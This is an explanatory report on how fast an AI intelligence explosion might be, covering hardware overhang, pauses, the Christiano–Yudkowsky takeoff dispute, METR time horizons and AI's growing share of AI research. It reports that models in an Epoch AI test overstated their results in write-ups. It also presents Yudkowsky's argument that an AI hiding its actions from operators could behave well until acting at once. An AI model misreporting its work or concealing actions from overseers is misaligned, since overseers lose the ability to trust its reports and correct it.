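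Nobody has measured how far away the ceiling is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats this distance as one of the four main inputs to its forecast. Eth and Davidson argue that AI could still improve a lot beyond the first systems that can do all AI research. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ computations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10²⁶. If AI could learn as efficiently as people, the same training run would need about a hundredth of the compute. Davidson's retraining model assumes 10²⁹ computations for the first fully automated researcher, which would leave room for a 100,000-fold improvement.

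The comparison is rough because estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain and the count leaves out what evolution built into the brain before birth. It also shows only how much less computing power human-level AI might need. It is little help in estimating how much more intelligent an AI on the same chips could be, although Eth and Davidson see no reason why human intelligence should be close to the maximum.

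Long training runs and poor coordination slow takeoff from the start, but a distant ceiling has little effect on the early pace. If the ceiling is well above superintelligence, takeoff will end before progress slows much. If it is lower, better software alone cannot complete the takeoff, and the rest will require more chips or a different kind of AI.

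## Hardware overhang: how many copies could run at once

The growth equation describes how an AI workforce grows once it exists. The workforce's starting size depends on how many copies of the first human-level system the available chips can run.

### Three kinds of overhang

People use "hardware overhang", the term for compute that is already waiting when the software arrives, for three different situations.

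The oldest version of the idea is a stockpile overhang. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why we need friendly AI*, imagined that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time someone finds them, hardware is so cheap and plentiful that AIs could soon outnumber people. For example, if the price of computation halves every two years and the software arrives twenty years late, the money that would have paid for one copy at the start of the delay pays for about a thousand at the end. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, so powerful AI is rare at first.

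A training overhang is the chips that trained a model, which are free to run copies of it once training ends. It can arise without a long delay in software development, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy.

A pause overhang builds when a law or agreement stops developers from training more capable models while chips keep improving and investors keep their money ready. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it by how far developers could quickly scale up their training compute if allowed. If they could go straight from 10²⁷ computations to 10²⁹, the overhang would be a factor of 100.

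### From training a model to running it

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a model performs about two operations for each of its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training on one token takes about six operations per parameter, because the computer also has to work out how to change each parameter, which costs about twice as much as the prediction itself. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

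training compute = 6 × N × D

compute to generate one token = 2 × N

tokens that the training compute could generate = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

In the time it takes to train a model, the training cluster can generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever the model's size. This assumes the chips are equally efficient at training and at generating tokens.

Suppose a model trains on 30 trillion tokens over 90 days. The same chips can then generate 90 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or a trillion a day. If an AI needs 500,000 tokens to do what a human researcher does in a day, the chips do the work of 2 million researchers.

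The cluster would do 2 million researcher-days of work a day with about 116,000 copies, if each generates 100 tokens a second around the clock. A researcher-day of 500,000 tokens is about 17 tokens a second over eight hours, so each copy does about 17 researcher-days of work every day. A smaller number of faster workers is probably more useful than 2 million slower ones, since some research steps have to come one after another.

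The training overhang grows as training runs get larger. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, assumes that developers with 100 times as much training compute train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. If training takes as long as before, the cluster can then run ten times as many copies, or 20 million researchers in the illustration. Faster training also increases the overhang, because finishing the original run in 45 days takes twice as many chips, which can run twice as many copies afterwards.

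### Estimates for a whole company

The cluster in the illustration would be a small part of a leading developer's hardware. If the model had 100 billion parameters, training it would take about 2 × 10²³ computations a day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that the chips OpenAI used to run its models could perform about 10²⁵ a day, fifty times as many. These chips were equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s and made up 44% of the company's compute.

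Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. Dividing the available compute by the estimated compute needed per GPT-5 token gives 10 to 100 trillion. Multiplying about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each, and adding a quarter for other customers, gives 20 trillion. The median of the combined estimate is 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into workers is harder. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour, which reduces the number to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI's overall median estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

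Chan and colleagues follow the same method but use a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

| Source of the estimate | Tokens a day | Tokens per working day of one person | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster (illustration) | 1 trillion | 500,000 | 2 million |
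| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion | 50,000–5 million | 2–200 million |
| Epoch AI, from human thinking speed | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from software tasks | 19 trillion | 800,000–8 million | 2.4–24 million |

The estimates share a method, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that the method is right. An older approach divides a company's compute by that of the human brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ computations a second, this approach implies that OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 workers, one seventieth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

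None of these figures means that OpenAI could replace millions of employees now. Epoch AI's estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and Chan and colleagues assume that an AI able to do expert research will cost about as much to run as today's models.

### Why the first workforce could be much smaller

Chips usually run a model less efficiently than they train it. Training handles many tokens at once, but a model writing an answer has to finish each token before it starts the next, so the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. Epoch AI assumes chips reach 5–30% of their theoretical speed when running a model. If they reach 30% in training but only 5% when running the model, the 2 million researchers in the illustration would fall to about 330,000. Developers can recover some of the loss by running models with less precise numbers.

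Long reasoning could reduce the workforce further. At 8 million tokens per working day, the top of Epoch AI's range for software tasks, the workforce falls from 330,000 researchers to about 21,000. The first system to reach human level might need even more tokens, because developers can often get better results by letting a model think for longer or by having many copies check each other's work. In the forum post's example, a developer pays a thousandfold premium to run ten AI researchers in 2029 instead of waiting until 2030 to run 10,000.

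The scarcity might not last long. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, a thousandfold premium would disappear in one to three years. So if reasoning were expensive, a large AI workforce would arrive gradually, over a year or more.

The company-wide estimates count all the hardware that runs models, but most of it already serves paying customers. If a company moved only a tenth of it to research, the range from Chan and colleagues would fall to between 200,000 and 20 million researchers. A company that expected a large lead over its rivals might accept the lost revenue and move more. It would also have to reserve chips for experiments.

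Finally, copies of one system tend to duplicate each other's work. The forum post assumes that a hundred times as many copies produce only ten times as much research. By that rule, replacing the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies with 2 million AI researchers would multiply output by 14, while 21,000 AI researchers would raise it by less than half. Trammell's limit on useful team size could further reduce the gain from a very large workforce.

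### Faster takeoff without self-improvement

A hardware overhang can speed up takeoff even if AI never improves its own software. Suppose a company builds an AI that can do an average engineer's job. If it has chips for only a hundred copies, the economy will hardly change until it gets more. If it can run 2 million copies of the same software, it gains a workforce about as large as the world's largest employer's. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that some advocates of AI safety consider a large enough number of human-level copies dangerous for this reason.

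The added workforce would be large relative to some fields but small relative to the whole economy. Epoch AI estimates that there would be 7 million digital workers and notes that the world's workforce is more than a hundred times larger, so they would not cause explosive economic growth even if they could do any job. But they would vastly outnumber human AI researchers. A software intelligence explosion started by the overhang would therefore begin with a much larger workforce than human researchers could provide.

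### What heavy spending changes

A stockpile overhang requires chips that AI developers have not yet found a use for. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one reader objects that developers should already have applied such resources to weaker AI. A possible answer is that AI below some threshold cannot use them. For example, a library is no help to a system that cannot read. But this answer explains the jump by the threshold, without explaining why there would be a threshold.

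The objection has become stronger as spending has grown. Lovely reports that the compute used to train AI models grew by a factor of about 100 million between 2010 and early 2024, and that demand for chips exceeded supply. Developers are unlikely to leave a huge stock of suitable chips idle while they compete to buy more.

Chips that are already in use can still be switched to a different model. If a new algorithm cuts the compute needed to run human-level AI by a factor of 100, a developer can run it on chips that were running a weaker model the day before. So heavy spending on hardware prevents a sudden jump only if software also improves in fairly small steps. That spending shrinks the stockpile overhang, but it also pays for larger training clusters, which enlarge the training overhang.

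### Whether building sooner makes takeoff slower

OpenAI used the idea of overhang to argue for building human-level AI soon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum post, quotes him as expecting shorter timelines to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". If chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, an early system will have fewer to run on, and further progress will have to wait for more.

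Hadshar and Lintz make the best case for this view in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They think compute overhang is plausibly lower now than it will be later, when a new computing technology or a sudden rise in investment might add to it. They also suggest that a year during takeoff is more valuable for safety than a year before it, because researchers will have more capable systems to study. But they accept that other effects of building AI sooner could outweigh these gains.

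A commenter on the forum post objects that in 2023 developers were spending far less on compute than they could. If human-level AI had arrived then, they could have greatly increased their spending afterwards. Altman's argument also fits a delay caused by a pause in research much better than a delay in which research continues. If researchers stop for ten years and then succeed almost at once, they will have ten years of unused hardware improvements to exploit. If they keep working for those ten years, they will put new chips to use as they become available.

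How much the unspent money matters depends on how quickly companies can buy chips with it. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result.

| What the company has to do | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million–$1 billion | 6 months |
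| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

If OpenAI's compute kept growing at the same rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until about 2035. Investors are also likely to check the returns from each stage before paying for the next. This supports part of Altman's argument, because developers who already use most of the available chips when human-level AI arrives cannot simply buy a hundred times more within months. They could still move chips quickly from other work. Epoch AI thinks companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two this way, even if their total compute grew more slowly.

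A different objection concerns Altman's own plans. In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. Lovely points out that even 1% of this sum would nearly have doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment, and that a larger supply of chips would increase the overhang Altman had warned about. OpenAI has since designed its own chip, Jalapeño, specifically for running models. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reports that Jalapeño produced more output per kilowatt than the commercial systems in the same test. More efficient chips let a data centre run more copies on the same power supply. Developers may use each new chip as soon as they receive it, which would limit the stockpile overhang, but the training overhang would still grow. The inconsistency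 between Altman's warning and his plans is a reason to doubt that concern about overhang determined OpenAI's strategy, but it does not show that his original argument was wrong.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares reject this argument for racing. Even if the first powerful AI used a large share of the world's compute, they argue, it might soon find better algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand faster successors run. They see a lot of room for improvement because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

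The comparison of electricity use is weak evidence of enormous waste, because one data centre can do the work of many people. If each of the 480,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 7 million digital workers use about 100 watts each, roughly as much as a human body. However, these workers cannot do everything a person can, and their number is very uncertain.

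Their other objection is stronger. If training powerful AI is more limited by compute than running it is, the chips become free to run copies as soon as training ends. The calculation above shows how large this effect could be. Building the AI sooner reduces the effect somewhat, because a training run that uses a hundredth of the compute leaves room for about a tenth as many copies. But there would be very few copies of the first AI only if running one took up most of the chips, as it might if it needed extremely long reasoning.

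Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that a slower takeoff would justify building more AI sooner. In their view, nobody is close to knowing how to make AI care about what its designers want, and hurrying does not solve that problem.

### Spending more or improving software

The effect of building sooner also depends on how developers do it. In the forum post's model, takeoff begins when money, hardware efficiency and software efficiency together reach a fixed level of capability. If developers get there mainly by spending more, they begin takeoff with worse software, so more easy improvements remain. They also have a larger training cluster, which can run more copies to find those improvements.

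The post compares a baseline with a scenario in which investment catches up three times as fast before takeoff. When the model includes only the remaining improvements, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year. When it also includes the extra copies, the maximum rises from 24 to 52. The post describes several of its parameters as arbitrary and says it could greatly overestimate the effect of the extra copies, so these figures are not forecasts. They do show why an earlier takeoff need not be slower. If investment would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway, raising it early has no effect on speed in the model.

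A reply to the post argues that the model underestimates the benefits of spending early. According to the reply, the world's spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years, so the pool of money available for training grows, and waiting leaves more hardware for a later, faster increase. The dispute is over whether the software overhang or the chip overhang would grow more during a delay.

### Pauses in other technologies

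The case against pausing AI development starts from the same concern. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse: that a pause would do more harm than good, and that it would help less than its supporters expect. The second claim needs much less evidence. If progress partly catches up after a three-year pause, the pause has delayed it by less than three years, but that shorter delay may still be useful.

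AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) examined whether technologies normally catch up after a pause, using several hundred graphs of technological progress from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies. It looked for technologies that had stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then advanced unusually fast because their inputs had improved in the meantime.

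The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, and jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly over two years, though the record did not quite return to its old trend. Progress in optical cables did pause and then fully recover, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three changes at once.

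AI Impacts suggests several reasons such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift bans completely. Scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and replaced the ban with strict guidelines the next year. A pause can also drive away investors and skilled people. And if AI developers buy fewer chips, chipmakers have less reason to improve them. AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one.

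The search is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests, because very few of the technologies had stalled for an outside reason while their inputs kept improving. In the one clear case, progress sped up afterwards. A commenter on AI Impacts' article adds that the main obstacle for most technologies is research on the technology itself, which a pause would also stop. For AI, the obstacle may be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models.

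Some estimates of this effect are too high. In the discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, a reader calculates that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause. That would require three new generations of chips in three years, each four times as good as the last. If compute per dollar doubled every two years instead, the same money would buy less than three times as much.

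### How a pause changes later speed

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which compute keeps growing. In the main scenario, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and the laboratory normally uses half of it to make AI more capable. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. Without a pause, takeoff lasts 18 months.

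After a one-year pause, the laboratory has four times as much compute as it would have had at the start. It can therefore follow the original path exactly while using an eighth of its compute for capability research. If it goes back to using half, Gan's equations imply a shorter takeoff.

| Policy | Share of compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | End of takeoff (months from the original start) |
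|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | One half | 18 | 18 |
| One-year pause, then the usual share | One half | 11 | 23 |
| One-year pause, then a reduced share | One eighth | 18 | 30 |

With the usual share, a year's pause delays the end of takeoff by only five months and shortens takeoff by seven. People would have less time to study each new level of capability but an extra year to prepare, so whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much safety research can achieve before the more capable systems exist. The overhang speeds up takeoff only if the laboratory uses it for capability research. With the reduced share, takeoff is no faster than without the pause, and the spare compute can go to safety research or customers.

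The scenario probably overstates how much compute would build up during a long pause, since it leaves out any fall in chip demand or increase in lead times. It also relies on the AI Futures Project's judgement of how productive safety research is, because nobody has measured it.

Proposals to slow AI development face the same problem. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes several options for the United States. One would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would stop the training of new frontier models. Another would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. Both rules would keep chips in use and companies in business, but companies could use the chips for capability research as soon as the rules ended. A third option would allow companies to do AI research only with models that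 finished training at least nine months earlier, so they could not immediately use copies of a new model to develop its successor.

The AI Futures Project considers the overhang more dangerous under an international agreement, which could last for years or even decades, than under American rules that might last about a year. At Gan's rate of growth, compute rises fourfold in one year and about a thousandfold in five. The project compares the unused compute to "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), mentions a similar arrangement, in which countries build data centres that others could easily attack if cooperation broke down.

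Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, lists overhangs among the ways slowing AI could do harm, but still thinks governments should develop the ability to slow it. Much of the harm from an overhang would come from lifting every limit at once. Regulators could instead let the share of compute used for capability research rise slowly after a pause, though this would work only if the rules and the means of enforcing them outlasted the pause.

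## Gradual rise or sudden jump: the dispute and the record so far

A hardware overhang is one way AI's abilities could jump, but Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether to expect a jump. Their dispute is mainly about how technical progress turns into effects on the world, and by late 2026 there was some evidence to test their views against.

### Why weaker AI should come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that can do something transformative, somebody will build one that does the same thing slightly worse. If the weaker version is useful, companies will adopt it rather than lose business to rivals that do. For example, an AI that handles 80% of a company's customer queries and passes the rest to a person saves most of the labour that a perfect one would save. So by the time superintelligence arrives, weaker AI should already have changed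 the economy a great deal.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and the mediocre kind will already have sped up research. The acceleration should therefore build up over years.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, because a fairly small change to an ape's brain led to cities and spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. AI developers are looking for such changes, so they should find them earlier and in smaller steps.

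### Why the effects could still be sudden

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has precursors, but he argued that a precursor could have 95% of the technology and less than 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, added little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance.

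Yudkowsky thought Christiano's answer about evolution missed the point of the example. Evolution added a fairly small number of genes to an animal suited to a chimpanzee's problems, and the resulting animal could also do nuclear physics. Yudkowsky concluded that at least one small design change brings a huge gain in generality, and that AI researchers might come across another. He granted that current training methods might follow a smoother path, since they produce systems that are broad but shallow. But he thought Christiano was assuming this path instead of deriving it.

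The chimpanzee example is good evidence that such changes exist, but weaker evidence about how quickly they take effect. Modern humans existed for roughly 300,000 years before the Industrial Revolution because knowledge had to accumulate first. AI could accumulate knowledge much faster, but the comparison with chimpanzees cannot show how much faster.

Yudkowsky also used the first nuclear reactor to show how a smooth process can have a threshold. An hour before the pile in Chicago could sustain a chain reaction, it was very close to doing so but produced almost no power. Raising k, the number of further neutrons each neutron produces, from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the total from one starting neutron from 10 to 100, but at 1 the total has no limit. Anyone watching only the power output would have had little warning. But Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added material and used the trend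 to predict when the reaction would sustain itself. The equivalent for AI is to measure how strongly each improvement speeds up the next, without waiting for effects on the economy.

Some of the thresholds Yudkowsky described come from an AI's surroundings. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would gain nothing by misbehaving, because they would catch it. One that could hide everything might act at once, so the operators would see good behaviour until it was too late. Regulation can create a similar threshold in the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. Yudkowsky expected world output to grow at close to its usual rate until an AI could get round such obstacles.

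The argument about hidden actions is a good reason not to rely on an AI's past behaviour as a warning. It weakens Christiano's economic claim less, because an AI doesn't need to hide anything to do useful work. Regulation is a bigger problem for that claim, although many industries, including software, have few rules of this kind.

### What each view predicts

| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
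|---|---|---|
| How much does AI change the economy before superintelligence? | Enormously, over several years | Perhaps very little |
| How does AI come to speed up AI research? | A little at first, then steadily more | Possibly from modest help to runaway improvement within a few generations of systems |
| What do people see beforehand? | Large effects that are hard to miss | Precursors whose importance is clear mainly in hindsight |

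Smooth progress so far is only weak evidence for Christiano's view, because Yudkowsky's is consistent with almost anything before the jump. Suppose someone gives the two views equal odds and thinks that smooth progress up to 2026 had a 90% chance on Christiano's view and a 60% chance on Yudkowsky's. Observing it should raise their confidence in Christiano's view only from 50% to 60%. A doubling of world output over four years, before any superintelligence, would be much stronger evidence for Christiano's view. A superintelligence that arrived while the economy was still growing normally would settle the question in Yudkowsky's favor.

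### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for technologies that suddenly jumped ahead of their past trend. It found ten events that each advanced at least one measure by more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

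These counts do not give the odds of a jump in AI. The researchers found some of their cases by following up suggestions of likely jumps, so the cases are not a random sample of technologies. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them look larger where that progress was slow. A sudden gain of about 10% counts as a century of progress for a technology that improves by 0.1% a year, but as less than four months for one that improves by 40% a year.

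Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but the first ones may not have released more energy per dollar. Christiano's argument is mainly about value for money, so a jump in energy per kilogram does not refute it. But the energy released by a single bomb mattered greatly in war, which supports Yudkowsky's point that a jump on one measure can be enough.

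### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the most widely used record of AI's progress on long tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and estimates how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The earlier rates in the table come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

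| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | 110 days | 10-fold |

Progress has therefore sped up, but without an obvious jump. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 because of larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning. Several such runs took place, and none produced a very large jump. This is modest evidence for Christiano's view, since scaling up could plausibly have produced a sudden gain.

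Whether the faster growth lasts depends on its cause. The post *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, which started as a small share of companies' compute spending and so could be scaled up very quickly. If so, growth should slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet. If AI's own contribution to research has since replaced the effect of that spending, growth could continue or speed up, but time horizons alone cannot show which cause is responsible.

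The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

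In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). However, the 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had very few tasks long enough to test it. In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though on a different set of tasks.

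An AI with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours fails half of all 27-hour jobs, so a company cannot simply hand those jobs over to it. If its chance of failing is the same in each hour of work, its time horizon is about four hours at 90% reliability and 23 minutes at 99%.

The largest omission from the trend is work that nobody can check quickly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. So the trend describes a large part of AI research,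 but not choosing what to work on.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows how steady gains can have a sudden effect. In July 2025, the best models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Fifteen months later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. A day later it withdrew three preprints, which contained a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

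This can happen without a jump in the underlying ability. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it.

| Chance of error at each step | Chance that the whole proof is right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Each reduction in the error rate might look like ordinary progress on a benchmark, but the first two reductions take the AI from finishing almost no proofs to finishing more than a third. Unsolved problems also accumulate for decades, so an AI that becomes good enough to solve some of them can solve many at once.

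In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that the speed of AI's advance in mathematics was a major reason he came to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The comparison is fair for the parts of AI research that consist of reasoning and programming. It is weaker for the rest, because a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, while AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

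Both sides can cite this case as evidence. Christiano was right that weaker systems would come first and that people would notice them, since the Olympiad results made news around the world. But the 2025 systems produced far less than a tenth of the new mathematics that followed a year later, so Yudkowsky was right that a precursor's impact can be a poor guide to its successor's. The jump stayed within one field and did not set off runaway improvement.

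### How much AI research AI does

Researchers disagree about when AI's work on AI counts as "recursive self-improvement". Whitfill and Cunningham point out in a note for METR that some use the term for any feedback from better models to further improvements, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for faster-than-exponential growth. Such feedback clearly existed by 2026, but full autonomy did not. AI companies have published several measurements of how far they are from full autonomy.

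Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI system, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic report on research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. OpenAI published its own figures in September 2026, and Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of how much AI the company's median researcher uses each day.

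| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by AI | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic's research and development work done with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Daily AI use by OpenAI's median researcher | Near $0 (February 2026) | About $600 (late August 2026) |

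The third row is the most informative because it measures completed work, not just code or spending. About three-quarters of the work in that row still depends on closer human involvement. The OpenAI figure measures research inputs, not results. It rose steeply in late July, and Willison guesses that this was because staff gained access to a stronger model.

AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

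In another experiment, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

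Anthropic also tested models' judgement by taking 129 moments in real research sessions where the human researcher had gone off course and asking models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that models' judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's, since Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Claude may also have favoured suggestions from a similar model.

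### A test of new ideas

Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent a new method from start to finish. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye describe asking models to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

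GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

The contrast with Anthropic's experiments is large, but the test is harsh. Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers who set out to beat existing training methods don't come up with one as good. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same starting point and budget. The test also covers only one invention. Still, it is better evidence about original research than code counts. The exaggerated write-ups are also a serious problem, because people would have to check the work of a large AI workforce before relying on it.

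Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a lot without such inventions, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, progress could be fast for some years even if results on Epoch AI's test are poor. But big ideas such as the transformer have also mattered, and without new ones, steady tinkering might stop producing improvements.

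### From code to research speed

An eightfold increase in code does not make research eight times as fast. METR (2026) suggests several reasons in a July note. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. It also writes a lot of low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which METR guesses is 5–20% as valuable as normal code. Researchers may also write some code because working with AI is fun.

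Faster coding also doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's job. If coding takes 40% of the working week and AI reduces that time to zero, the researcher gets through only 1.7 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.6). In a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

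Even if researchers really became four times as productive, AI progress would not be four times as fast, because it also depends on compute. Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of progress differ widely. Anthropic claims it would take about a 40-fold gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and thinks about fivefold would be enough. The table shows what each estimate implies if the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power, an assumption made here for comparison.

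| Source of the estimate | Productivity gain needed to double progress | Progress if productivity rises fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| METR's July note | 3.5-fold | 2.2 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | 5-fold | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to Redwood | 8-fold | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood interprets it | 40-fold | 1.3 times |

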